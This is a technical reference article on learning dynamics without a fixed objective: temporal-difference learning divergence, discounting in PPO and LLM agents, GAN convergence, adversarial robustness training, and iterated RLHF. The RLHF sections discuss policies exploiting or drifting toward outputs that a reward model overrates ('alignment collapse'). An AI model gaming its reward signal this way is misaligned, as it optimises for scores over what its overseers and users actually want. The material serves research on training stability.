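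Nota and Thomas use temporal-difference learning to show that an update can have good guarantees without being a gradient. They cite a 1997 proof by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, which covers value estimates that are weighted sums of fixed features and are trained on data from the policy being evaluated. Under standard conditions, these estimates converge, and their error is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest error the features allow. With very small steps, the distance between the weights and their final values shrinks throughout training. This distance is another Lyapunov function, but calculating it requires knowing the final weights.

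Outside those conditions, the method can diverge. In a textbook case, one parameter w gives an estimate of w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. There are no rewards, so the right answer is w = 0. If the data contain only moves from state 1 to state 2, each update to w is proportional to (2γ − 1)w, and w grows without limit if γ is above ½. These updates then follow the gradient of a positive multiple of w², the squared error, so here too training maximizes what the engineer wanted to minimize. Data from the actual policy would also include the move from state 2 to the end of the task, which adds a −4w term to the update and makes the estimates converge. With neural networks, however, even data from the actual policy do not guarantee convergence.

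PPO trains a value model to make such estimates, and a setting called λ controls how far the training targets rely on the model's own predictions. At 0 the target uses the next estimate, and at 1 it uses only the rewards that the policy went on to receive. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) recommends first training a language model's value model with λ = 1 on answers from a fixed policy, which turns the problem into ordinary gradient descent. *VAPO* (2025) also recommends λ = 1 for the value model's targets.

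### Why the shortcut often works

Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, restored the missing factor in PPO and compared the two versions on simulated robots. The usual version did better in eight of 12 combinations of robot and discount factor, even when they scored both by discounted return.

They suspected that the later steps help by teaching the network useful internal features. To test this, they built a third version in which later steps trained only the network's shared lower layers, through a separate output that did not control the robot. This version beat the corrected one in all eight of those cases and roughly matched the usual one in five of them.

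They then changed the tasks so that rewards switched sign partway through, at a point where discounting had made them almost worthless. The usual version now lost by a wide margin in 10 of the 12 cases. It gave full weight to steps that called for the opposite behavior, much as the second step does in the one-parameter task. So leaving out the discount factor helps if later steps resemble earlier ones, but can make performance much worse if they don't.

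Setting γ to 1 would remove the mismatch, but Zhang and colleagues found that this usually made PPO worse, even when they scored it by total undiscounted reward. Wang and colleagues found that, on three small tasks, the usual update sometimes learned faster than the corrected one at low values of γ. The two generally became more alike as γ approached 1.

### How far this affects language models

Engineers who train language models on single answers mostly avoid the problem by not discounting. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) describes γ = 1 as common practice with language models, and *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains that this setting avoids penalizing long answers. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it doesn't discount either.

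PPO can reintroduce an effect similar to discounting through λ, which also affects how it assigns credit to tokens. If the value model is exact, λ doesn't change the expected update. But if the value model returned zero for every token, a token k steps before the end would get λ^k times the final reward, just as if λ were the discount factor γ. At λ = 0.95, a token 100 steps before the end would get 0.6 percent of the reward. Real value models fall between these extremes. *TPPO* (2026) sets both γ and λ to 1 in its main experiments.

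Discounting is more common when a language model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools or in a simulated world, but it is still optional. *EPO* (2025) trains agents on simulated household tasks with γ = 1. Moonshot AI trained its search agent, *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), mainly with REINFORCE, multiplying the reward for step i of a successful attempt with T steps by γ^(T−i). These are the same weights as in the chain of choices above. An average task takes 23 steps, so at γ = 0.95, for instance, the first step would get about a third of the weight of the last.

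Moonshot AI discounts to encourage shorter searches, but discounting can do this with a fixed objective. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) multiply the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens in the answer. Every token then shares the same discounted reward, and the average of that reward is a fixed function of the parameters. They also use a penalty that does change, because it depends on a reference policy they update during training. On grade-school mathematics problems, a seven-billion-parameter model's answers shrank by 22 percent, from 218 tokens to 170, and accuracy stayed at 91 percent. They had picked a γ that preserved accuracy in training, and stronger discounting could reduce accuracy.

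Other methods mix discounted and undiscounted credit. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compares whole attempts by their total reward, and actions taken in the same state by the discounted reward that followed. In one example, a shopping agent opens the wrong item, goes back and then buys the right one. Discounting gives the wrong click less credit than the right one, although both belong to a successful attempt. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same two comparisons and reports 86 percent success on household tasks with the whole-attempt comparison alone, 85 percent with the same-state comparison alone and 93 percent with an equal mix. The comparisons differ in more than discounting, so these figures do not isolate the effect of leaving out the discount factor.

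The robot experiments suggest that leaving out the discount factor would matter most for agents that need to behave differently in late steps than in early ones. One example is an agent that should search widely at first and commit to an answer at the end, using the same parameters for both.

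## Adversarial training

Without a discount factor, training can lack an objective even when the rewards are fixed. In adversarial training, the rewards also change, because a second model supplies them and learns from the first model's outputs.

### Generator and discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the best-known example in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator receives a sample x, which may be real or generated, and outputs D(x), the probability that x is real. Both losses come from one quantity:

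V = average of log D(x) over real samples + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated samples

Each round of training updates the discriminator to increase V and then the generator to decrease it. The generator's outputs make up half of the discriminator's training data, and the discriminator is the generator's loss function. The generator's environment therefore depends, through the discriminator's parameters, on everything the generator has produced so far.

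Early in training, the discriminator identifies fakes easily and log(1 − D) is almost flat, so Goodfellow and colleagues recommend that the generator maximize log D instead. For a fake with a D of 0.01, the gradient of this "non-saturating" loss with respect to the discriminator's raw score is 99 times as large. Training still has the same fixed points, but the two networks' objectives are no longer exact opposites. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) note in *Many Paths to Equilibrium* that most GANs use the non-saturating loss, while much of the theory is about the original one.

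### The bilinear game

The simplest model of this kind of training has two parameters. One player chooses x to minimize the product xy, and the other chooses y to maximize it. The solution is x = y = 0, where neither player can gain by moving alone. With infinitely small steps, training follows

dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x

If x starts at 1 and y at 0, y rises because x is positive, and the rising y makes x fall. When x reaches 0, y has reached 1 and x is falling fastest, so x becomes negative and y starts to fall. The pair circles the origin forever, and x² + y² stays constant.

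Real training takes finite steps, and if both players move at once with step size η, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1 the distance grows by only half a percent per step, but after 100 steps it is about 1.64 times what it was. If the players take turns instead, so that y responds to the new x, then x² + y² − ηxy stays constant and the pair moves around an ellipse.

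The update field (−y, x) is not a gradient, because its Jacobian is antisymmetric. Its trajectories are closed circles, so it is not a rescaled gradient either and has no strict Lyapunov function.

The feedback on the x player still passes through one number, y. In Metz and colleagues' terms, this feedback is one-dimensional but not monotone, because a rise in y helps negative values of x and hurts positive ones. The value of y depends on the whole history of x.

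### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, showed that an actual GAN can behave like this. In their Dirac-GAN, every real sample is the number 0 and the generator always outputs the number θ. The discriminator gives each input x a score of ψx, with higher scores for suspected fakes. Training follows

dθ/dt = −gψ, dψ/dt = gθ, where g = 1/(1 + e^(θψ))

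Since g is always positive, this is the bilinear game at a varying speed, and the path is again a circle. When θ reaches the real data, the discriminator's slope ψ is at its steepest and pushes θ past it. With simultaneous steps the path spirals outwards at every learning rate, while alternating steps produced stable cycles in experiments. The non-saturating loss converges here with infinitely small steps, but extremely slowly.

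Earlier work had proved that GAN training converges near a solution if real and generated samples are spread throughout the space of possible samples. Photographs are not spread out this way, because almost every random grid of pixels looks like noise. Mescheder and colleagues argue that real images lie on a thin surface within that space, and that the usual loss does not flatten the discriminator's slope at right angles to the surface. The generator can then keep overshooting in those directions, as θ does in the two-parameter GAN.

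### Penalties on the discriminator's slope

The remedy is to penalize steep discriminators. The penalty R1 is γ/2 times the average squared slope of the discriminator at real samples, where γ sets its strength. R2 is the same at generated samples. In the Dirac-GAN both equal γψ²/2, which adds −γψ to the update of ψ. The quantity that used to be constant then falls:

d/dt ½(θ² + ψ²) = −γψ²

Training now converges, and the squared distance to the solution is a Lyapunov function, but the update is still not a gradient. If γ is below 1, the parameters spiral inwards. In that case, the update still has a forward component all the way around small circles centred on the solution, so it also fails the rescaling test.

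Mescheder and colleagues prove that training GANs in general with R1 or R2 converges if it starts close enough to a solution, the generator can reproduce the data exactly, and the discriminator can detect any small departure from them. R1 also let them train on all 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photo collection, where unpenalized training soon produced only a few kinds of image. A popular alternative penalty, which pulls the discriminator's slope towards 1 instead of 0, does not make the Dirac-GAN converge, because a slope of 1 pushes the generator away from the solution.

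*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) builds on this with a model called R3GAN. An ordinary discriminator only has to separate fakes from real samples, so a generator can succeed by moving all its outputs just across one boundary, leaving out large parts of the data. R3GAN discourages this with a loss that depends on the difference between the discriminator's scores for a fake and a real sample. The paper proves that training with this loss alone does not always converge, but that it does converge near a solution when an R1 or R2 penalty is added.

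They then trained small networks on images of 1,000 equally common kinds. With R1 alone, training diverged early under both the ordinary loss and the new one, and changing γ from 0.1 to 100 did not stop the divergence under the new loss. With R1 and R2 together, training was stable under both losses. Networks trained with the ordinary loss produced 693 of the 1,000 kinds, and those trained with the new loss produced all of them.

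The theorem applies only near a solution, so it is consistent with the failure of R1 alone. Early in training, fakes are far from the real data, and a penalty at real samples does not prevent the discriminator from becoming extremely steep elsewhere. A proof of local convergence is therefore little evidence that a training run will get close enough to a solution for the theorem to apply.

Stable training also allowed R3GAN to use newer network designs. On faces, it reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for the older StyleGAN2. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Most of the improvement came from the newer designs. When added to a stripped-down StyleGAN2, the new loss reduced FID from 12.46 to 11.65, and the newer designs then reduced it to 7.05.

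### Retraining the discriminator before every step

The verdict changes if engineers train the discriminator to its optimum before each generator step. Let p(x) be the frequency of x in the real data and q(x) its frequency among generated samples. Goodfellow and colleagues show that the best discriminator is

D*(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x))

and that substituting it into V gives

V = −log 4 + 2 × JSD(p, q)

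JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero only if p and q match. Since p never changes, this is a fixed function of the generator's parameters.

The generator's update is still myopic because it treats the discriminator as fixed, but the term it leaves out is zero. The discriminator already maximizes V, so small changes to it have no first-order effect on V. Suppose the real data are tosses of a fair coin and the generator produces heads 80 percent of the time. The best discriminator gives heads a 0.38 probability of being real and tails 0.71. If we hold it fixed, V rises at a rate of 0.77 as the generator's share of heads rises. Differentiating the formula with the JSD gives the same rate.

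This argument applies only when the two players have opposite aims, so it does not cover the non-saturating loss. Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* that ignoring the discriminator's response can change which loss the generator minimizes. With the non-saturating loss and a perfect discriminator, a short calculation shows that the generator minimizes the KL divergence of an even mix of real and generated samples from the real data. This is also a fixed function, but it differs from both the JSD and the average of −log D* that the generator appears to minimize.

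Goodfellow and colleagues' proof that the generator ends up matching the data assumes that both networks can represent any function, that the discriminator reaches its optimum before each generator step, and that training adjusts the generator's probabilities directly in small steps. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) gives a version of the proof for parameters, which requires the relevant gradients to exist. In their experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues took one discriminator step per generator step, because fully training the discriminator each time would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset. They also trained a network's parameters instead of adjusting the probabilities directly, and this kind of training can settle on a solution that isn't the best one.

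*GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge* (2022) splits a generator step into moving the generated samples to better positions and then fitting the network to the moved samples. The fit requires each sample to match its own target, although only the overall distribution matters. This requirement alone can make training diverge.

Even when the ideal conditions hold, the fixed objective may be useless. In the Dirac-GAN, the JSD has the same value for every θ except 0, so its gradient cannot guide the generator. There is also no best discriminator, because a steeper one always does better. Fedus and colleagues tested a similar case, with real samples on one line and generated samples on a parallel line. The JSD is constant until the lines meet, yet GANs with the non-saturating loss learned to match the data. They did worse with 100 discriminator steps per generator step than with 1, 5 or 10, even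 though more steps bring training closer to the condition that guarantees a fixed objective.

Franceschi and colleagues found a case in which the fixed objective is useful and the discriminator doesn't have to be perfect. They analyse an infinitely wide discriminator whose loss is the difference between its average scores for real and generated samples. If engineers reset the discriminator to zero before each generator step and train it for a fixed time, the generator follows the gradient of the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a fixed measure of the distance between two distributions.

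The bilinear game shows why the reset matters. If y restarts from 0 and trains for a time τ while x is held fixed, it reaches τx. The x player then moves in the direction −τx, which is gradient descent on τx²/2. Without the reset, y is a running total of every past x, and x and y circle the origin.

### Letting one player learn faster

A learner can treat other learners as part of its environment if they are frozen, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* observes, but not if they are all learning at once. A compromise is to let the discriminator learn much faster than the generator, so that the discriminator has nearly converged each time the generator is updated.

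*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) proves that training with separate learning rates for the generator and discriminator converges to a local Nash equilibrium, where neither network can improve by making a small change on its own. The proof requires both learning rates to shrink over time, with the generator's becoming negligible compared with the discriminator's. It also requires that, for any fixed generator, the discriminator settles at an optimum that shifts smoothly as the generator changes. If the two rates stay comparable, theory guarantees only that training keeps returning to a region around the solution, and that region can be very large.

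The requirement that the discriminator can settle is essential. In the bilinear game, making y learn K times faster gives dy/dt = Kx. Then Kx² + y² stays constant, so x and y keep circling, only faster, however large K is. With a penalty, dy/dt = K(x − γy), so for each x there is a value, x/γ, where y can settle. If K is large, y stays close to that value as x changes, and x moves downhill on x²/(2γ). Mescheder and colleagues found that separate learning rates did not help the unpenalized Dirac-GAN. Heusel and colleagues got better results with separate rates on several image collections, however, so the method can help even when no one has checked its conditions.

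### Training against worst-case inputs

Adversarial training also refers to a way of making classifiers robust. Tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, can make a classifier mislabel it. Engineers therefore train on altered images, chosen to be as damaging as possible within a set limit. The aim is to minimize the worst-case loss

φ(θ) = average over examples of max_δ L(θ, x + δ)

where δ is the alteration. The worst alteration depends on the classifier, so there is environmental feedback. But φ is a fixed function of θ, because the attacker starts afresh each time and has no memory of earlier classifiers.

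Danskin's theorem, which also underlies the ideal GAN, gives the gradient of φ. According to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), engineers can find the worst alteration, hold it fixed and take the ordinary gradient there. The loss must change smoothly with θ, and the attack must find the true maximum. A stricter version of the theorem, in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), also requires the loss to be convex in the parameters, a condition that neural networks violate.

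When two alterations are equally bad, a training step that lowers the loss on one by 1 may raise it on the other by 2, so the worst-case loss rises. This flaw would disappear with infinitely small steps, because training would switch to the other alteration as soon as it became the worse one, and the worst-case loss would fall overall. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) discusses the flaw and a method that combines the gradients from several alterations.

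Inexact attacks are a more serious problem. Real attacks increase the loss over a limited number of steps and may stop at a local maximum or somewhere worse. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an extreme example, a one-neuron network that should output 0 for the input 0. The worst altered input is 1, but the loss is flat at the input 0, so an attack that starts there never moves. The attack finds no weakness, the training gradient is zero, and training stops without fixing the weakness.

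*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* partly justifies training on attacks that find only a local maximum. A local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region, so the training step still makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. However, the region can differ from one step to the next, so the steps do not optimize one fixed objective. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply in practice, but reports that the trained classifiers resist at least the kind of attack used in training.

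Adversarial training may also use the wrong loss. Engineers want fewer mistakes, but they can't differentiate a count of mistakes, so the attacker and the classifier both use a smooth substitute. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this substitution voids every guarantee about robustness, since an input that maximizes the substitute need not cause a mistake. They give the attacker and the classifier different objectives. Their classifiers were about as robust as those trained with the standard method, and did not lose robustness late in training, as those often do. However, Danskin's argument no longer applies, because the attacker no longer maximizes the loss that the classifier minimizes.

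### Ran's classification

Ran (2026), in *Endogenous Regime Switching Driven by Scalar-Irreducible Learning Dynamics*, instead classes adversarial training as scalar-reducible. This means that some smooth function V of the parameters never rises during training (∇V·F ≤ 0 everywhere, where F is the direction in which training moves the parameters). Ran puts nearly all of machine learning in this class, including GANs. Ran's example of adversarial training is the bilinear game with objective xy. Ran acknowledges that the players circle but attributes this to the shape of xy, and counts the game as reducible because that one function defines it.

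The function xy does not steadily rise or fall during training, because the players push it in opposite directions. Along the path, it changes at the rate x² − y², so it rises when x is further from zero than y and falls when y is further from zero. Over a full circle, it rises and falls twice.

A bigger problem is that every learning process meets the definition of scalar-reducible, because a constant V never rises. Requiring V to fall whenever training is still changing the parameters would fix this, but the bilinear game would then no longer be scalar-reducible.

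Ran also uses the same motion as an example of the opposite class. The paper builds a "scalar-irreducible" system by adding the field ω(−θ₂, θ₁) to the system's slow parameters. With ω = 1, this is the field of the bilinear game. Ran's reason for calling the system irreducible is that no function has this field as its gradient. This is the gradient test, which is much stricter than the paper's own definition.

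Only one of Ran's arguments holds. If each switch between modes of behavior lowers a quantity V by at least some fixed amount, and V can't fall below a certain level, the switching must eventually stop. Endless switching should therefore be expected only where no such V exists. By that standard, unpenalized adversarial training is irreducible, while the ideal GAN with a fully retrained discriminator is reducible.

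### Cycles, chaos and ways to converge

*Constants of Motion* (Piliouras and Wang, 2021) surveys results showing that standard learning methods in zero-sum games can diverge or become chaotic as well as cycle. *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) proves that the replicator equation, applied to games with a finite table of payoffs, can approximate almost any smooth motion as closely as desired. Its example is the Lorenz system, the standard illustration of the "butterfly effect".

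The theorem rules out a general theory that predicts where learning in games will lead. It does not show that GANs are usually chaotic, because these games need not be zero-sum and the researchers designed the payoffs to produce the motion. The Lorenz example also has vanishing regret, meaning that in the long run each player does about as well on average as it would have with the best single strategy. Good average performance is therefore not evidence that training is settling down.

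Piliouras and Wang prove that if a continuous function stays constant throughout training, any chaos must stay within a set of points where that function has a single value. They use this to show that chaos is negligible when players with the same goal take turns following their gradients. In the bilinear game, which is adversarial, alternating steps also conserve a quantity, x² + y² − ηxy, so the pair (x, y) stays on one ellipse.

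Conserved quantities can also guide training to a solution. The adjustment that Letcher and colleagues propose uses the antisymmetric part of the game's Jacobian to add a correction to each step. In the bilinear game, the correction points straight at the solution:

dx/dt = −y − λx, dy/dt = x − λy

The squared distance x² + y² then shrinks at the rate 2λ(x² + y²), and the pair spirals in. For general games, they prove convergence near stable resting points if λ and the step size are suitable. They also trained a GAN on data made of 16 clusters, where ordinary simultaneous training failed completely and the adjusted version converged quickly. However, Piliouras and Wang cite a construction of smooth games in which no reasonable gradient-based method converges.

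Without a single objective, engineers also lack a simple way to track progress. Letcher and colleagues note that the losses of a GAN's two networks do not reliably indicate the quality of its images. A generator's loss can rise because its images got worse or because the discriminator got better, so engineers have to look at the images.

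## Reward models retrained on the policy's outputs

A reward model that engineers keep retraining resembles a GAN's discriminator, since it scores another model's outputs and then learns from them. Unlike the discriminator, it learns from people's judgments of which outputs are good. If their preferences stay the same, the policy has a fixed target even though the reward model's scores keep changing.

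### The training loop

The basic method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the iterated version, each round has four steps:

1. Sample pairs of outputs from the current policy.
2. Ask judges which output in each pair is better.
3. Refit the reward model to their answers.
4. Train the policy against the new reward model, usually with a penalty for straying from a reference policy.

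The next round starts with outputs from the new policy.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. It gives each output y a score r(y) and sets the probability that a judge prefers y to y′ at

σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

A lead of one point means that about 73 percent of judges prefer the higher-scoring output.

The judges' preferences stay fixed in this loop, but the fitted scores change. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that a score implicitly compares an output with the others in the reward model's training data, so the scores change when a new policy produces different outputs. However, Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, note that if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the best policy for some training objectives is the same whichever outputs the judges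 compare. The feedback therefore comes from the reward model's errors, which depend on the outputs engineers fit it to.

### A one-number example

The following example is this reference's own. Let y be the amount of detail in a policy's answers, and let the judges' true utility be

U(y) = y − y²/2

Detail helps up to y = 1, where utility is ½, and then becomes tiresome. At y = 2 utility is back to 0, as if the answers had no detail at all. The reward model scores an answer φy. To keep things simple, the judges give ratings instead of comparing pairs. After every small policy step, engineers refit φ so that the score of the current answer equals its true utility:

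φ = U(y)/y = 1 − y/2

Suppose training starts at y = 0.5, where φ = 0.75. If engineers never refit the reward model, more detail always earns a higher score, so y grows without limit. At y = 4, the score is 3 but the true utility is −4.

Refitting the reward model stops this growth, but too late. Utility peaks at y = 1, but φ is still ½ there, so training keeps adding detail until φ reaches 0 at y = 2, where utility is also 0. This happens even though the reward model scores every answer the policy gives along the way correctly. Training would stop at the peak if it followed the slope of the utility curve, which is 1 − y, but φ is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the curve.

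An update that accounts for refitting would follow the score that the policy will have afterwards. That score is (1 − y/2)y, and its slope is

(1 − y/2) − y/2 = 1 − y

The extra −y/2 is the effect of y on φ. With it, training stops at y = 1.

Engineers can get the same result by improving the reward model and leaving the policy's update alone. Let the score be φy + c, and let the answers vary symmetrically around their average y. The least-squares line through their ratings then has a slope of exactly 1 − y. (Without any variation, infinitely many lines fit equally well.)

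| Reward model | Push on y | Stops at | Utility there |
|---|---|---|---|
| φy, frozen at y = 0.5 | 0.75 | never | – |
| φy, refitted | 1 − y/2 | 2 | 0 |
| φy, refitted, and the update accounts for it | 1 − y | 1 | ½ |
| φy + c, refitted | 1 − y | 1 | ½ |

Because it has only one parameter, even the refitted φy model has a potential, y − y²/4, but this is not the judges' utility. The model also has no optimization principle in the biologists' sense, because answers with y = 1 and y = 4 can each invade the other. When y = 1 is established, φ is ½ and an answer with y = 4 scores higher. When y = 4 is established, φ is −1 and an answer with y = 1 scores higher. The feedback passes through one number, φ, but it is not monotone, because a rise in φ helps detailed answers relative to brief ones.

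### The term that standard training drops

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, derive the general form of the missing term. Let J(θ, φ) be the policy's expected score minus its penalty, where θ is the policy's parameters and φ the reward model's. Let φ*(θ) be the reward model that results from refitting on the policy's outputs. The gradient of the score after refitting is then

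∇F(θ) = ∇_θ J + (dφ*/dθ)ᵀ ∇_φ J

Standard training follows only the first term, so it is a myopic update. The second, "parameter-steering" term is −y/2 in the one-number example.

The corresponding term is zero in the ideal GAN because its two networks have exactly opposite objectives. A reward model is instead trained to minimize its own prediction errors, so small changes in φ can still raise or lower the policy's score, and the term is usually nonzero.

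The derivation requires the reward model's loss to be strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Neural networks' losses don't meet this condition. When Gauthier and colleagues checked a small network at 81 points during training, the loss curved downwards in at least one direction at every point.

Computing the term exactly is also impractical for large models, so they propose an approximation, which they call foresighted policy optimization. It adds this correction to each output's score:

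−γ(r − U)‖∇_φ r‖²

The correction lowers the scores of overrated outputs and raises those of underrated ones. In the one-number example, training with the correction stops at the best point, y = 1, only if the correction's weight γ is 1. It stops at about y = 1.6 when γ = 0.1 and at about y = 0.53 when γ = 10.

This "relaxed" version needs the judges' opinion of every output it corrects. A "lookahead" version avoids that by estimating the error from how the reward model's scores changed at its last update.

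Restoring the full gradient maximizes the score after refitting, which equals true utility plus any error that remains. If the judges can be fooled, or if the reward model still overrates certain outputs after retraining, the full gradient also favors policies that produce more of that error, so it does not guarantee good behavior.

### Does retraining help?

Gauthier and colleagues argue that standard iterated training suffers from "alignment collapse", in which the policy drifts towards outputs that the reward model overrates, and feedback on those outputs reinforces the errors. They prove that for linear reward models without an intercept, an idealized version of training settles beyond the best reachable point, as in the one-number example.

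They also trained policies that output a list of ten numbers, with a true utility that peaks at one particular list. The reward model was a small network with two layers of 32 units, trained only on the 50 most recent outputs. Standard training first moved towards the peak and then drifted away, while training with the relaxed correction ended close to it. However, standard training had little trouble when they widened the reward model's layers to 256 units. It also approached the peak when the small reward model kept all its past data, though keeping the last 500 outputs did not reliably help.

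Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) judge retraining more favorably in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 million or 160 million parameters, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. In each round, they added judgments on 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

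In the first round, the simulated judge's rating fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model each time kept positive ratings even far from it. The gap between the reward model's scores and the judge's also narrowed. Most methods improved little after the third round, and the reward model still overrated the policy's outputs somewhat after the fourth.

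The best results came from training each new reward model on the preference data from every round and restarting the policy from the original model. Averaging several rounds' reward models was less effective than pooling the data, although larger reward models narrowed the difference. Continuing from the previous round's policy was risky because policies that had learned to exploit an early reward model often failed to recover, even after retraining improved the reward model.

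Wolf and colleagues identify the loop as performative prediction, where a model changes the data it is meant to predict. They note that a standard convergence guarantee fails because small changes in the reward model can greatly change the policy.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they make different comparisons. Wolf and colleagues compare retraining with a single round in which the reward model is frozen. Gauthier and colleagues compare retraining with an update that also accounts for retraining. In the one-number example, as in the papers, a frozen model does worst, ordinary retraining does better, and accounting for retraining does best. Both papers also find that larger reward models and complete data histories help.

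They do disagree about how serious the remaining problem is in realistic training, and the evidence for collapse in language models is thin. Gauthier and colleagues trained the one-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-1B for 500 rounds with one prompt each. In each round, the policy wrote eight short responses and learned from the one with the highest score. They then had another language model choose the better answer when comparing the trained versions on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

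| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed correction against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63% |
| Lookahead correction against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 55% |
| Relaxed against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 66% |

These results show that the corrections changed the outcome, but not that standard training collapsed, because the comparisons don't include the model before training. Collapse was also more likely than in a typical pipeline, since only the reward model's final layer could learn.

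The relaxed correction had a further advantage because it used the simulated judge when choosing responses. The judge was a frozen copy of the policy's starting model and scored each response by the probability it assigned to the text, so using it this way tends to pull the policy back towards where it started. In several of the paper's examples, the relaxed version won or avoided an error by declining to answer. The lookahead version is a fairer test because it does not use the judge to choose responses, but its lead is small. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. All the training used a single random seed.

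Neither study used human judges. New judgments also seem to matter more than refitting itself. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) tested refitting a reward model's final layer during training. The labels were derived from the original reward model's scores, so they repeated its mistakes, and the refitted model did only slightly better than one that was not refitted.

### When preferences form a cycle

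So far, every output has had a true utility. People's combined preferences may not work like that, even if each person is perfectly consistent. Suppose that equal numbers of judges hold three rankings of the answers A, B and C:

- A over B over C
- B over C over A
- C over A over B

Two-thirds of the judges prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. These majorities form a cycle, so no set of scores can reproduce them. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that cycles can also arise when different qualities decide different comparisons, such as accuracy in one and tone in another.

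If judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, repeatedly retraining the reward model can make the policy cycle among the three answers. When the policy mostly answers A, nearly all informative comparisons involve A, so the reward model gives C the highest score, about 0.69 above A, and B the lowest. The policy moves to C, and the next reward model scores B highest. After the policy moves to B, the next reward model scores A highest. The top answer keeps changing even though the judges' preferences stay the same. The feedback has two dimensions, as in rock–paper–scissors.

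The cycle persists even with small steps. Suppose each answer's reward is the share of judges who prefer it to an answer drawn from the current policy. Under the replicator equation, the product of the three answers' probabilities stays constant, so the policy circles the even mix forever.

With steps of finite size, the outcome depends on what else engineers update. Chen and colleagues analyse rounds in which the new policy is proportional to

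reference probability × exp(β × win rate against the sampled answers)

where a larger β allows larger changes. If both the reference and the sampled answers come from the current policy, the product of the three probabilities in this example falls every round, so the swings grow. If the reference stays at the even mix, a short calculation shows that small deviations die out when β is below 6√3, or about 10.4, and grow when it is above. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that large updates and heavy use of the policy's own outputs can cause lasting oscillations, and they identify settings that guarantee convergence.

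They also find that preferences with a clear order can make the policy collapse onto a single answer. Their condition, strong transitivity, requires that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C at least as strongly as either of those preferences. The ranking is then the same whichever answers the judges compare. In evolutionary terms, this collapse is successful optimization, and it is a problem only if engineers wanted variety.

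In an intermediate case, a majority prefers one answer to each of the others. That answer always has an above-average win rate, so its probability never falls under the replicator equation. This probability is a useful Lyapunov function because engineers can find the winning answer from the preferences alone. But the remaining answers may form a cycle, in which case training would start to circle if the winner became unavailable, so no optimization principle works under every constraint.

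*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. It also shows that, with at least three judges whose rankings are random draws from a standard model, the probability of a cycle rapidly approaches 1 as the number of possible responses grows. With three judges, a hundredfold increase in the number of responses also makes an overall winner roughly ten times less likely.

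These results probably overstate the practical problem. Random rankings exaggerate disagreement about answers of clearly different quality, and a single cycle among thousands of responses counts even if the policy never gives any of the responses in it. The results don't show how often cycles occur among answers a trained policy might plausibly give, which is an empirical question.

### Seeking an equilibrium instead

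Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two outputs and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the prediction for a pair does not depend on which policy produced it. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes several other methods that estimate preference probabilities directly, without forcing all outputs into one order.

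The policy's goal becomes a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each try to produce the preferred output:

π* = the policy π that maximizes the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

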